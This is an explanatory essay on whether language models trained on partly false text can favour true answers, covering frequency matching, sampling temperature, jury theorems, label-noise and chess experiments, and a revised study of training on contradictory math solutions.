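# Can a language model learn what is true from text that is partly false?

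## What does it mean for a model to find the truth in contradictory text?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until those probabilities fit a very large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and forum threads. That collection contradicts itself. Most pages that name the capital of Australia name Canberra, but some name Sydney, and pages disagree much more on subjects where people have money or pride at stake. Some researchers expect a capable model to sort the true from the false by itself. Others think a model can only reproduce what its text contains, so someone has to remove the false pages first.

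### From text to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it gives a probability for each possible next token. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines the probability of a whole sentence as the product of its tokens' probabilities. So a model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every complete answer to a question.

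Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first stage, which *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes as the majority of the training process. The training software takes a passage of real text, computes the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as questions paired with good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

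The answer a model gives also depends on the rule for picking one from its probabilities. The simplest rule is to draw at random in proportion to them. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. At T = 1 they stay the same. Lower temperatures favor the most likely answers, and close to zero the model gives its top answer almost every time.

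### Why the training objective contains no term for truth

Pretraining reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The less likely the model rated a token, the higher the loss.

Take a single question x. Write p(y|x) for the share of the training text that follows x with answer y, and q(y|x) for the model's probability of that answer. The expected loss is then

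−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the text's answers, depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so the loss is lowest when q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that the model's output probabilities come to reflect frequencies in the training data. This is frequency matching, and the formula has no term for the world outside the text.

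Suppose ten passages answer the question about Australia's capital, four with Canberra and six with Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 and Sydney 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.673 (in natural logarithms). Raising Canberra to 0.9 and lowering Sydney to 0.1 more than doubles the loss, to 1.424. A model that is certain of Canberra has an infinite loss, because it gives the six Sydney passages zero probability. Pretraining on these passages alone would therefore lower a better-informed model's probability for Canberra towards 0.4.

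Lowering the temperature makes the frequency-matching model less accurate in this example. It answers Canberra 40% of the time at T = 1, 31% at T = 0.5, and almost never as T approaches zero. If Canberra had been the majority answer by six to four, lowering the temperature would have made the model reliably right.

Real base models seem to behave roughly like this, though the evidence is indirect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the ones with the same meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was correct. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, so where about 70% of the samples agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. They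 argue that if a model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. However, they checked the answers against answer keys and did not count passages in the training text, and calibration of this kind would look much the same on any subject where most of the text is right.

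### What the argument leaves open

The equation is conditional on x, which is all the text before the answer, including the style of the page and the claims already made on it. Suppose all four Canberra passages come from encyclopedias and all six Sydney passages from a travel forum. A model that picks up the difference can give Canberra a probability of nearly 1 after encyclopedic text and Sydney nearly 1 after forum text, which reduces its loss from 0.673 to almost 0. The model is still matching frequencies, but to reduce the loss this way it has had to learn which answer appears in which kind of source. The formula does not determine how the model will answer a bare question typed by a user, which resembles neither source.

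Falsehoods do cluster in this way, at least a little. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used a set of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false. If these fell at random, two events from one article would both be false with a probability of 0.00044; the observed figure was 0.0009, about double. Marked events in news articles differ from rival claims on the open web, but even slight clustering can help a model predict text. Once a page has contained one false statement, another becomes more likely, and a model that uses this pattern predicts the page better. In the paper's simplified case, the gain is greatest when true and false text are evenly balanced.

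The result also depends on whether the false passages agree with each other. The low-temperature model above failed because six passages agreed on Sydney. If those six had each named a different city, Canberra would still have appeared in four passages and each wrong city in only one, so the same model would have been right every time.

No model reaches q = p, either, because its capacity and its data are both finite. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems with no false rule in the text. When scored on a fixed list of candidate answers, a model with 86 million parameters put 99.7% of the probability on the correct one, while a model with 3.5 million put only 64.1% on it. The rest went to answers that never occurred in the text. Scarce data has a similar effect on models of any size. Kalai, Nachum and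 colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, since no pattern connects a person to a date.

The effect of later training depends on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, as *Know When You're Wrong* points out, so the model still learns to match text, but the text is different. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to favour answers that score highly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it systematically breaks the calibration of base models. It can also reduce errors copied from the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining reduces some of these, including common misconceptions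 and conspiracy theories. Whether reinforcement learning favours true answers in general depends on whether the people or programs scoring the answers can identify which are true.

### Two expectations about the same loss

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the optimistic view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". On his account, the way to compress statistics is to model their causes. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a physics student who asks a professor a question, which the professor thinks about silently before answering. Predicting the answer accurately requires predicting those thoughts and what the professor knows about physics.

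The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia conflicts with thousands of passages that place the parliament, the embassies and much of the public service in Canberra, and a good model has to predict those passages too. Learning one consistent picture of Australia, along with who tends to get it wrong, may be a simpler way to predict all of this text than keeping a separate tally for each sentence.

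In Sana's podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, describes training a network to recognise handwritten digits when half of the labels are wrong. Its error still drops to 5% or less, and he concludes that large networks "can do much better than their training data". *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which Hinton co-authored, reports a test of the same design. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when trained with correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. The researchers corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by training on the same image with different labels.

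The result is striking, but it supports the optimistic case less than Hinton suggests. Guan and colleagues attach a condition, "provided the teacher's errors are random". They spread the wrong labels across the nine other digits, so even at 80% corruption the right label was still on a fifth of the images of each digit, while each wrong label was on about 9%. A network that only matched these frequencies and gave its top answer would also pass this test. Each label also came with an image whose shape is evidence of the right digit, while a sentence about a capital city comes with no comparable evidence.

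The physicist example has a gap too, because the internet also contains text by people who are confidently wrong about physics. A model that predicts their text well must model their thinking too, and being able to predict both them and the physicist doesn't determine which the model will sound like. Sutskever suggests prompting the model for what a person of great insight would do and letting it extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. That might work, but it means the model has to be prompted for the insight.

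On the other side, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2021) that "the training data is the source of the patterns" and that the system reproduces them in use. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) recommended putting resources into curating and documenting datasets "rather than ingesting everything on the web". They were asking for care in choosing the data, but not for the removal of every false statement. Kalai and colleagues describe the problem as "garbage in, garbage out", since large corpora contain many factual errors and base models may replicate them. They consider this too obvious to need formal treatment.

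The strongest argument for removing falsehoods from training text applies however capable the model is. The model is trained to predict text, so where a falsehood is popular and consistent, the best prediction is the falsehood. A better model would only reproduce it more exactly, so the text itself has to change. Elon Musk, who complains of "far too much garbage" in uncorrected data, wants to rewrite the corpus on these grounds, according to The Decoder's article *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*.

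People disagree about whether to remove text from training data because it is false, but nobody in this dispute defends training on the raw web. As late as September 2022, the pseudonymous writer roon, whom Willison (2022) quoted on his blog, described researchers feeding their models "barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet" in the belief that scale mattered more than cleaning. Developers now routinely remove spam, duplicates and garbled pages, and many score documents for quality with a classifier. These filters don't check whether a document is true. They would keep a well-edited article that names Sydney as Australia's capital and might remove a misspelt post that correctly names Canberra.

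### Representing, stating and acting on the truth

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. One is that a model can represent the truth, meaning that something inside it differs between true and false statements. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a body of work in which a single dividing plane separates true statements from false ones across subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities. They say that "true" in such results means "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data", and in their own toy model the true answer is by definition the frequent one. On the ten passages above, that plane could well put Sydney on the true side. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model represents the truth, unless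 the test includes questions on which most of the text is wrong.

It is a separate claim that a model states the truth by default, meaning that it answers correctly when a user asks a plain question without hinting at whose answer they want. This depends on how often true and false answers appear in the training text, on the sampling temperature and on later training. A model may encode the right answer in a form that a probe can read and still give the wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues cite work in which shifting the activations along the truth direction makes truthful completions more likely, and other work in which a model's predictions differ from what it encodes.

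Acting on the truth is more demanding still, because the model has to use the fact without being asked about it. A model might name Canberra as Australia's capital in a quiz but book a flight to Sydney when told to plan a visit to the Australian parliament, so a quiz alone would not detect the error.

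## Why can the average of many unreliable texts be more accurate than each of them?

If the six wrong passages about Australia's capital had each named a different city, Canberra would have been the most common answer. The correct answer can be the most common one on any question where people make their mistakes independently, because their wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

Suppose 1,000 people each write a page answering the same question. Each has a 40% chance of being right and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, all equally likely. About 400 pages will then contain the right answer and about 100 will contain each wrong one, so the most common answer is almost certain to be right.

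### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument goes back at least to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury choosing between two verdicts. He showed that if the jurors judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and this probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror's chance is below one half, the effect reverses, and a large jury is almost certain to be wrong.

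When there are more than two options, a group can choose the right one by voting even if each voter is right less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. With enough voters, the right option will almost certainly win if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, each voter's chance of being right only has to exceed 1/k, where k is the number of options.

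The number of voters needed can be large, though. List and Goodin calculated what happens when each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing three wrong ones. The right option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301. So averaging should help most on questions that many people have answered independently. When a fact appears in only a dozen passages, the most common answer can easily be wrong by chance. For the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument that appear only once in the text, there are no other passages to average.

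### What temperature does to a majority and to a myth

At temperature 1, a frequency-matching model gives each answer as often as it appears in the text, rather than always choosing the most common one, so in the example above it is right only 40% of the time. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so the true answer's 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each of the six errors' 0.1 becomes 0.01. The true answer's share is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. At T = 0.25, it is 98%.

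Now keep the truth at 40%, but let one popular myth have 50% and a single other error 10%.

| Temperature | Truth, with six scattered errors | Truth, with one shared myth | The myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% | 71% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At T = 0.25, the truth's lead of four to one over each scattered error grows to 256 to one, while the myth's lead of only five to four over the truth grows to about 2.4 to one. The truth makes up the same share of the text in both cases, so knowing how much of a corpus is false isn't enough to predict whether averaging will help.

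### Chess models that outplay their training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define transcendence as a model scoring better on average than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They prove that this is impossible at temperature 1 if each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model's distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one. At low enough temperatures, the model beats the best expert exactly when the experts' combined top answer does.

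A model can provably be more accurate than the single noisy expert it learns from, if that expert picks at random from all possible answers with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. With ten possible answers and ρ = 0.9, the expert gives the right answer 19% of the time, including lucky guesses, and each wrong one 9% of the time. A model trained on this expert alone and sampled near temperature zero would always be right. A model can also provably outperform several experts who are each reliable in one area and guess at random elsewhere. Ten such experts, each covering a tenth of the questions, produce the same 19% and 9% when averaged. Both proofs assume that the errors are uniformly random, so no wrong answer can be more common than the right one.

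Chess is a better test because real players don't err at random. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on text records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500, where higher ratings mean stronger players. The data included the moves and results but not the ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

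The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, and they outperformed their training players only at low temperatures. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

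The model trained on games capped at 1500 did not exceed a 1500 rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data. They found that players' choices of move in common positions varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that the same relation does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

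This is plausible, but three datasets are weak evidence for it. Low variety can also mean that players agree on a good move, and only agreement on a bad one would make the vote wrong. Perhaps most players at the 1500 level share the mistakes that remain there, in which case more games of the same kind would not help.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But the models were given the passages, so this tests reading more than recall from contradictory training text. Zhang and colleagues describe the chess result as removing errors, and say they have no evidence that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning.

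### Wrong labels and random words

Earlier work on image recognition had shown that a network can learn the right label even when it is only slightly more common than each wrong one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 images with random labels for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so for every 101 images of a given digit, about 11 had the right label and about 10 had each of the wrong ones. A network trained on this mixture still recognised more than 90% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with ten random labels for each correct one reached 85% accuracy.

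They then skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for errors spread evenly over K classes in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Given unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K−1)/K. With ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the right label is no more common than each wrong one. This is the same condition as List and Goodin's 1/k.

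Even when errors are random, a network needs more clean labels as the share of noisy ones grows. In the digit experiments, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues found that clean labels always gave better results than the same quantity of noisy ones.

The errors cancel during training. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the training software averages these pushes over a batch of examples. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured the directions in an untrained copy of GPT-2, a small language model, using ordinary text and text with randomly replaced tokens. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the average similarity was 0.52 for pairs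 of clean examples and 0.001 for pairs of corrupted ones. In a large batch, the clean pushes therefore add up while the corrupted ones mostly cancel.

Peng and Jin also trained GPT-2 on web text in which they replaced half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones. They kept the amount of correct text the same and used batches twelve times as large to keep training stable. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They call this increase modest, but it means the model's typical probability for the correct token halved.

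Frequency matching explains nearly all of that increase. A model that matched the corrupted text perfectly would assign half its probability to random tokens and half to real ones, which alone would raise its loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69. The observed rise was 0.72. So the model may have learned which real tokens are likely almost as well as it would have from clean text, while also learning that half the tokens were noise.

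Random tokens are much easier to average out than false claims, which are usually fluent and often appear on many pages. Peng and Jin studied a closer analogue in images by changing labels in CIFAR-10 so that every mislabelled image of one class received the same wrong label. With a third of the labels wrong, the network was 88% accurate, compared with 89% when the errors were random. With half of them wrong, its accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 85% for random errors. At a third, the right label was still twice as common as the wrong one, and at a half they were equally common. Experiments with coherent errors in text test the same condition on language models.

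### When sources write about what they know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. The paper therefore distinguishes averaging, which it calls skill denoising, from two other ways a model could outperform its sources.

To test all of them, the researchers built a large network of invented facts, so that none could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs about them. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs.

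Skill denoising assumes that the experts write about the same topics, that the test questions come from those topics, and that the experts' errors are uncorrelated. The experiment met the last condition by drawing each expert's errors independently. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

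Skill selection replaces the assumption that everyone writes about the same topics with the assumption that people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that matches the frequencies in the text is right 95% of the time, while each expert averages 75% over the two fields. This works even at temperature 1. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the two experts are no longer equally likely to have written about a given question. If they wrote equally about both fields, the model would be right 75% of the time, the same as each expert.

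For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can outperform both in this way only if

average over questions x of [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

Here r(a, x) is expert a's score on question x, and g(a|x) is the share of the text on that question that a wrote. The product is positive when the better expert on a question also writes more about it.

In the experiment, a model trained on text from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. However, the experts were unusually selective about what they wrote. Even in the least selective setting, they were five times as likely to write down a fact they were certain to get right as one they were certain to get wrong. Text on contract law or crystallography may come close to this, since few non-experts write about either, but text on diets probably doesn't.

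Skill generalisation concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, so a model would have to combine the two facts to give the birthplace of the book's author. This assumes that the facts have a common structure, and that learning this structure is simpler for the model than memorising every combination. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's accuracy to over 60%. The experts in this test made no errors, so it shows that a model can combine true facts from different sources, but not whether it can use them to correct false ones.

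### From chess moves to factual claims

The averaging argument is weaker for factual writing than for chess. Chess players study the same openings but mostly choose their own moves, whereas people who write about facts often copy them from others.

Copying reduces the number of independent votes. Suppose each person who researches a question has the same chances as List and Goodin's voters: 40% of choosing the right answer, and 30%, 20% and 10% of choosing each of three wrong ones. If 1,001 people research the question independently and each write a page, the right answer is almost certain to be the most common. If only 11 people do so and others copy each of their pages 90 times, there are still 1,001 pages, but the right answer is the most common only 51% of the time. The copies make the most common answer look well supported, but they don't make it more likely to be right.

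Copying also changes the shares when people copy a false claim more often than the truth. In the opening example, the right answer was on 400 pages and each wrong answer was on 100. If writers copied each page with one of those errors four times and copied nothing else, that error would be on 500 pages and the right answer on 400. Removing duplicate pages undoes some of this, but a myth retold in new words still counts as another page.

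People can also make the same mistake without copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when the voters don't influence each other. Shared evidence, language and methods give voters common reasons to be right or wrong. Sydney is Australia's largest city and the one that most foreigners can name, so people who have never read each other's pages may all guess that it is the capital.

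One possible repair is to assume that votes are independent once these common causes are held fixed. For example, among people who all know Sydney and have never heard of Canberra, knowing one person's answer gives little further help in predicting another's. But the theorem also requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong, and these people aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because holding enough causes fixed to make the votes independent almost always reveals some misleading situations in which most people are wrong. It therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

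Averaging therefore helps a language model on most questions and hurts it on some. Suppose nine questions in ten have the scattered errors of the table above and one in ten has the shared myth. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raises overall accuracy from 40% to 91% but lowers accuracy on the myths from 40% to 29%. A general-knowledge test would show only the large improvement unless someone scored the myths separately.

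## Does training favour the correct answer when a corpus contradicts itself?

Averaging can make the truth a model's most likely answer, but it leaves the truth's probability equal to its share of the text. A stronger claim would be that training itself favours the truth, so that a model trained on equal amounts of true and false text gives the true answers more than half of its probability. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

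The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a large preference for correct solutions. Krestnikov has since withdrawn several of its claims because they failed his own controls. The current version, which adds experiments from August 2026, reports a much smaller preference in fewer of the models. Readers may still see the older figures, since summary pages such as OpenTrain's have carried an early abstract by Krestnikov in which models pick the correct answer with 65% to 85% accuracy.

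### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. The total for a whole text is the cross-entropy loss in bits, so training a model to reduce its loss also trains it to compress its text.

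Krestnikov combined this with the minimum description length principle, according to which the best theory of some data is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the length of the theory M, and L(D|M) is the length of the data D once the theory is known. A few rules of algebra generate the correct solutions to any number of problems. Random errors follow no rule, so a model has to memorise each one, and their description grows with the number of problems. A coherent error, such as always computing a × b as a × (b − 1), takes about as long to describe as the correct rule. He therefore predicted that training would favour correct answers over random errors but not over a single coherent error.

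Several false rules should fall in between. Suppose there are N of them and each problem gets one at random. Each rule is short, but nothing in a problem indicates which rule applies, so recording that choice, which he calls the selector, takes log₂ N bits per problem. By this argument, even two false rules should give the truth an advantage.

The argument has a gap because a language model has to predict all of the text, including the wrong solutions, rather than choose one theory and discard the other. For example, a problem's solution might be correct half of the time and otherwise contain one of eight equally likely errors. The best code uses one bit to record whether the solution is correct and, if it is wrong, three more to record which error it contains. A correct solution then takes one bit and a wrong one takes four. But four bits correspond to a probability of 1/16, so the eight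 errors together still have a probability of one half. Errors that are hard to compress increase the number of bits needed to store the text, but they don't make the correct solution more likely.

The best possible predictor would not favour the truth, so if training does, the reason must lie in how real networks learn. Krestnikov now presents his compression predictions as informal motivation, and compression as one interpretation of his results.

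### The contradictory problems

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with a step-by-step solution in English. In the random-error version, the wrong solution to each problem contains a random mistake. In the coherent version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. Correct and wrong solutions appear equally often and in the same format, so a model can't use frequency or style to tell them apart.

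The core models have 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters and a design similar to GPT-2's. Later experiments use models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. Every model starts from random parameters, so it can't have learned arithmetic from the web beforehand.

Krestnikov originally measured pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution of a problem than to one wrong solution. With random errors, pair accuracy rose from 65.3% in the smallest of the four model sizes to 85.2% in the largest. With coherent errors, it stayed between 43.5% and 51.0%. Training seemed to favour the truth when the errors were random, and more strongly in larger models.

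### Why the truth wins every pair

Frequency matching alone would produce high pair accuracy on random errors. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the other half are spread evenly over N possible errors. A frequency-matching model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With eight possible errors, each error gets 0.0625, so the correct solution is more probable in every pair, even though the model puts as much total probability on false solutions as on true ones. The baseline for pair accuracy is then 100%, and it is 50% only when there is a single possible error.

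A model scored on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions can get a perfect score while putting most of its probability on incorrect ones. If it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.2 and each of eight incorrect ones 0.1, the incorrect solutions add up to 80%, but the correct one is still more probable in every pair.

The experiment with several false rules shows how misleading this can be. It used models with 3.5 million parameters and text in which half the solutions were correct.

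| False rules | Truth, under frequency matching | Each false solution, under frequency matching | Measured pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 16.7% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 88.3% |

Krestnikov now reports this experiment as a negative control and no longer offers it as evidence for a mechanism. The jump between one false rule and two was presented in an earlier version of the paper as the most revealing evidence for the compression argument, but frequency matching predicts a jump in the same place. With one false rule, the two solutions are equally likely, while with two, the correct solution is twice as likely as either alternative. A perfect frequency matcher would therefore choose the correct solution 100% of the time as soon as there were two false rules. A small model estimates these probabilities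 imprecisely, so it chooses the correct solution more reliably as that solution's lead grows, which would explain the gradual rise after the jump.

He also uses pair accuracy in a more direct test of compressibility. Across nine kinds of corpus, he compared it with how well gzip, a common file-compression program, could compress the test solutions. The rank correlation was 0.67, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the calculation. That would be weak evidence even if pair accuracy were a sound measure.

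An earlier version also said the preference for truth survived when 90% of the solutions were wrong, because the correct solution still won 67% of pairs. The current version puts that figure at 59.9% and no longer treats it as evidence of a preference. If the wrong solutions are spread evenly over ten errors, each error has a probability of 9%, just below the correct solution's 10%.

Pair accuracy is still useful because, near temperature zero, the correct answer only has to be more probable than each error separately. When Krestnikov had the models write out solutions to 500 problems at that setting, those trained on random errors solved 30.5% at the smallest size and 52.8% at 86 million parameters. Those trained on coherent errors solved 20.8% and 35.6% at the same sizes. Models trained on random errors therefore solved more problems, but averaging could explain this without any preference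 for truth.

### The aggregate share

The current version replaces pair accuracy with a measure that counts all the possible errors together:

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)]

The errors in the sum are all the wrong solutions that the corpus generator could have produced for that problem. A model that matches the frequencies in a half-true corpus scores exactly 50%, however many different errors are possible. A higher score means the model gives the correct solution more probability than its share of the corpus.

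At 86 million parameters, the aggregate share for truth against random errors was 59.0%, while pair accuracy for the same models was 87.4%. The apparent excess over 50% was therefore 9 points by aggregate share and 37 by pair accuracy. Krestnikov considers the effect established at 86 million parameters, on two corpora, but not in smaller models.

In the smaller models the truth's share was well under half. Pair accuracy exceeded the aggregate share by about 53 points in the two smallest sizes and by 45 points at 26 million parameters, which implies shares of very roughly 12%, 22% and 36%. These low shares don't show that small models prefer falsehood, because the models also spread probability over wrong solutions they have never seen. The smallest model did this even when its training text contained no false rule. The measure is therefore biased downwards, most strongly in small models.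 It shows no preference for truth in these models, but it probably couldn't detect a slight one.

The bias is much smaller at 86 million parameters, where a model trained without false rules put almost no probability on errors, so the 59% deserves more weight. Training should correct the 59%, since it departs from frequency matching, but the training pressure to do so is tiny. If a model gave the truth 59% on every problem when the text was correct half of the time, its loss would be only about 0.016 higher per solution (in natural logarithms) than if it gave 50%. The unavoidable uncertainty about whether the next solution is correct contributes 0.693 to the loss.

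A second experiment at this size varied how many wrong solutions the text contained for each correct one. Krestnikov had to select problems less strictly for this experiment, which is why the first row is 56.3% instead of 59.0%.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Truth's share of the text | Truth's aggregate share | On problems with solutions of matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
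| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

This is probably the best evidence in the paper that training does more than match frequencies. Even when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the models gave correct solutions a probability 11 to 16 percentage points higher than their share of the text. A plausible reason is that learning a correct rule helps a network predict thousands of solutions, while learning a random mistake helps with only one, so the network learns the rule earlier and better. But each row comes from only two training runs, and in the last row the models still put about two thirds of their probability on errors.

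### One false rule is as good as the truth

With a single false rule, each problem has only one wrong solution, so 50% is the right baseline for pair accuracy. The results for coherent errors therefore still held after the revision. Pair accuracy was slightly below 50% in most models, partly because the false solutions were shorter by 0.58 tokens on average, and a model tends to give shorter texts higher probability. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the truth's aggregate share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models treated the true and false rules about equally.

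When the false rule was more common than the true one in the training data, the smallest models usually gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one. They did so in 72% of pairs at a ratio of 40 correct solutions to 60 false ones, 85% at 30 to 70, and 90% at 20 to 80. These percentages are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the models gave to the false solutions. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the false solution the higher probability in every pair at all three ratios, so the shortfall from 100% reflects the small models' imprecision more than any tendency to favour the true rule.

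Coherent errors are more predictable than random ones, and there are fewer of them to choose from. To test the effect of predictability alone, Krestnikov ran what he calls a learnable-selector control with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. There are still several false rules, but a model can learn which one applies to a given problem. If the compression argument is right, this should remove some of the truth's advantage, because the false system is compressible again.

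The truth's aggregate share did shift, but he treats compression as only one possible explanation. The corpora he compared differed in other ways, and he has not established why the share fell below the frequency-matching value. Training was also short, with models of 1.12 billion or more parameters completing less than half a pass through their training text. The control justifies further study of the compression argument, but I don't expect it to persuade a sceptic.

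### Checking the false rule against other facts

Sutskever's argument for optimism was that a false claim conflicts with other things a model has to predict. Krestnikov tested this in an early version of the paper by adding observations that contradicted the false rule. For example, the rule might give 40 items for ten groups of five, followed by a report that someone had counted 50. Even when half of the problems came with such observations, the models gained almost no preference for correct solutions. The false rule always fell short by the same amount, a, so the models could learn the discrepancy as another regularity.

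Giving a different excuse for each discrepancy didn't help either. If the excuses were hard to compress, the false theory should have been too, but on plain problems without observations, training still favoured the correct answer in only 48% of pairs. The figure was just under 50% when one standard correction explained every discrepancy.

In one experiment, training did favour the correct answer over a single false rule. Each solution ended with a check, such as undoing every step of a calculation to return to the starting number. The check came out exactly after correct steps, but after false ones it left a remainder that depended on the numbers in the problem. The smallest models favoured the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% on the ordinary coherent corpus. When Krestnikov removed the check but kept the same problems, the figure dropped to 44.3%.

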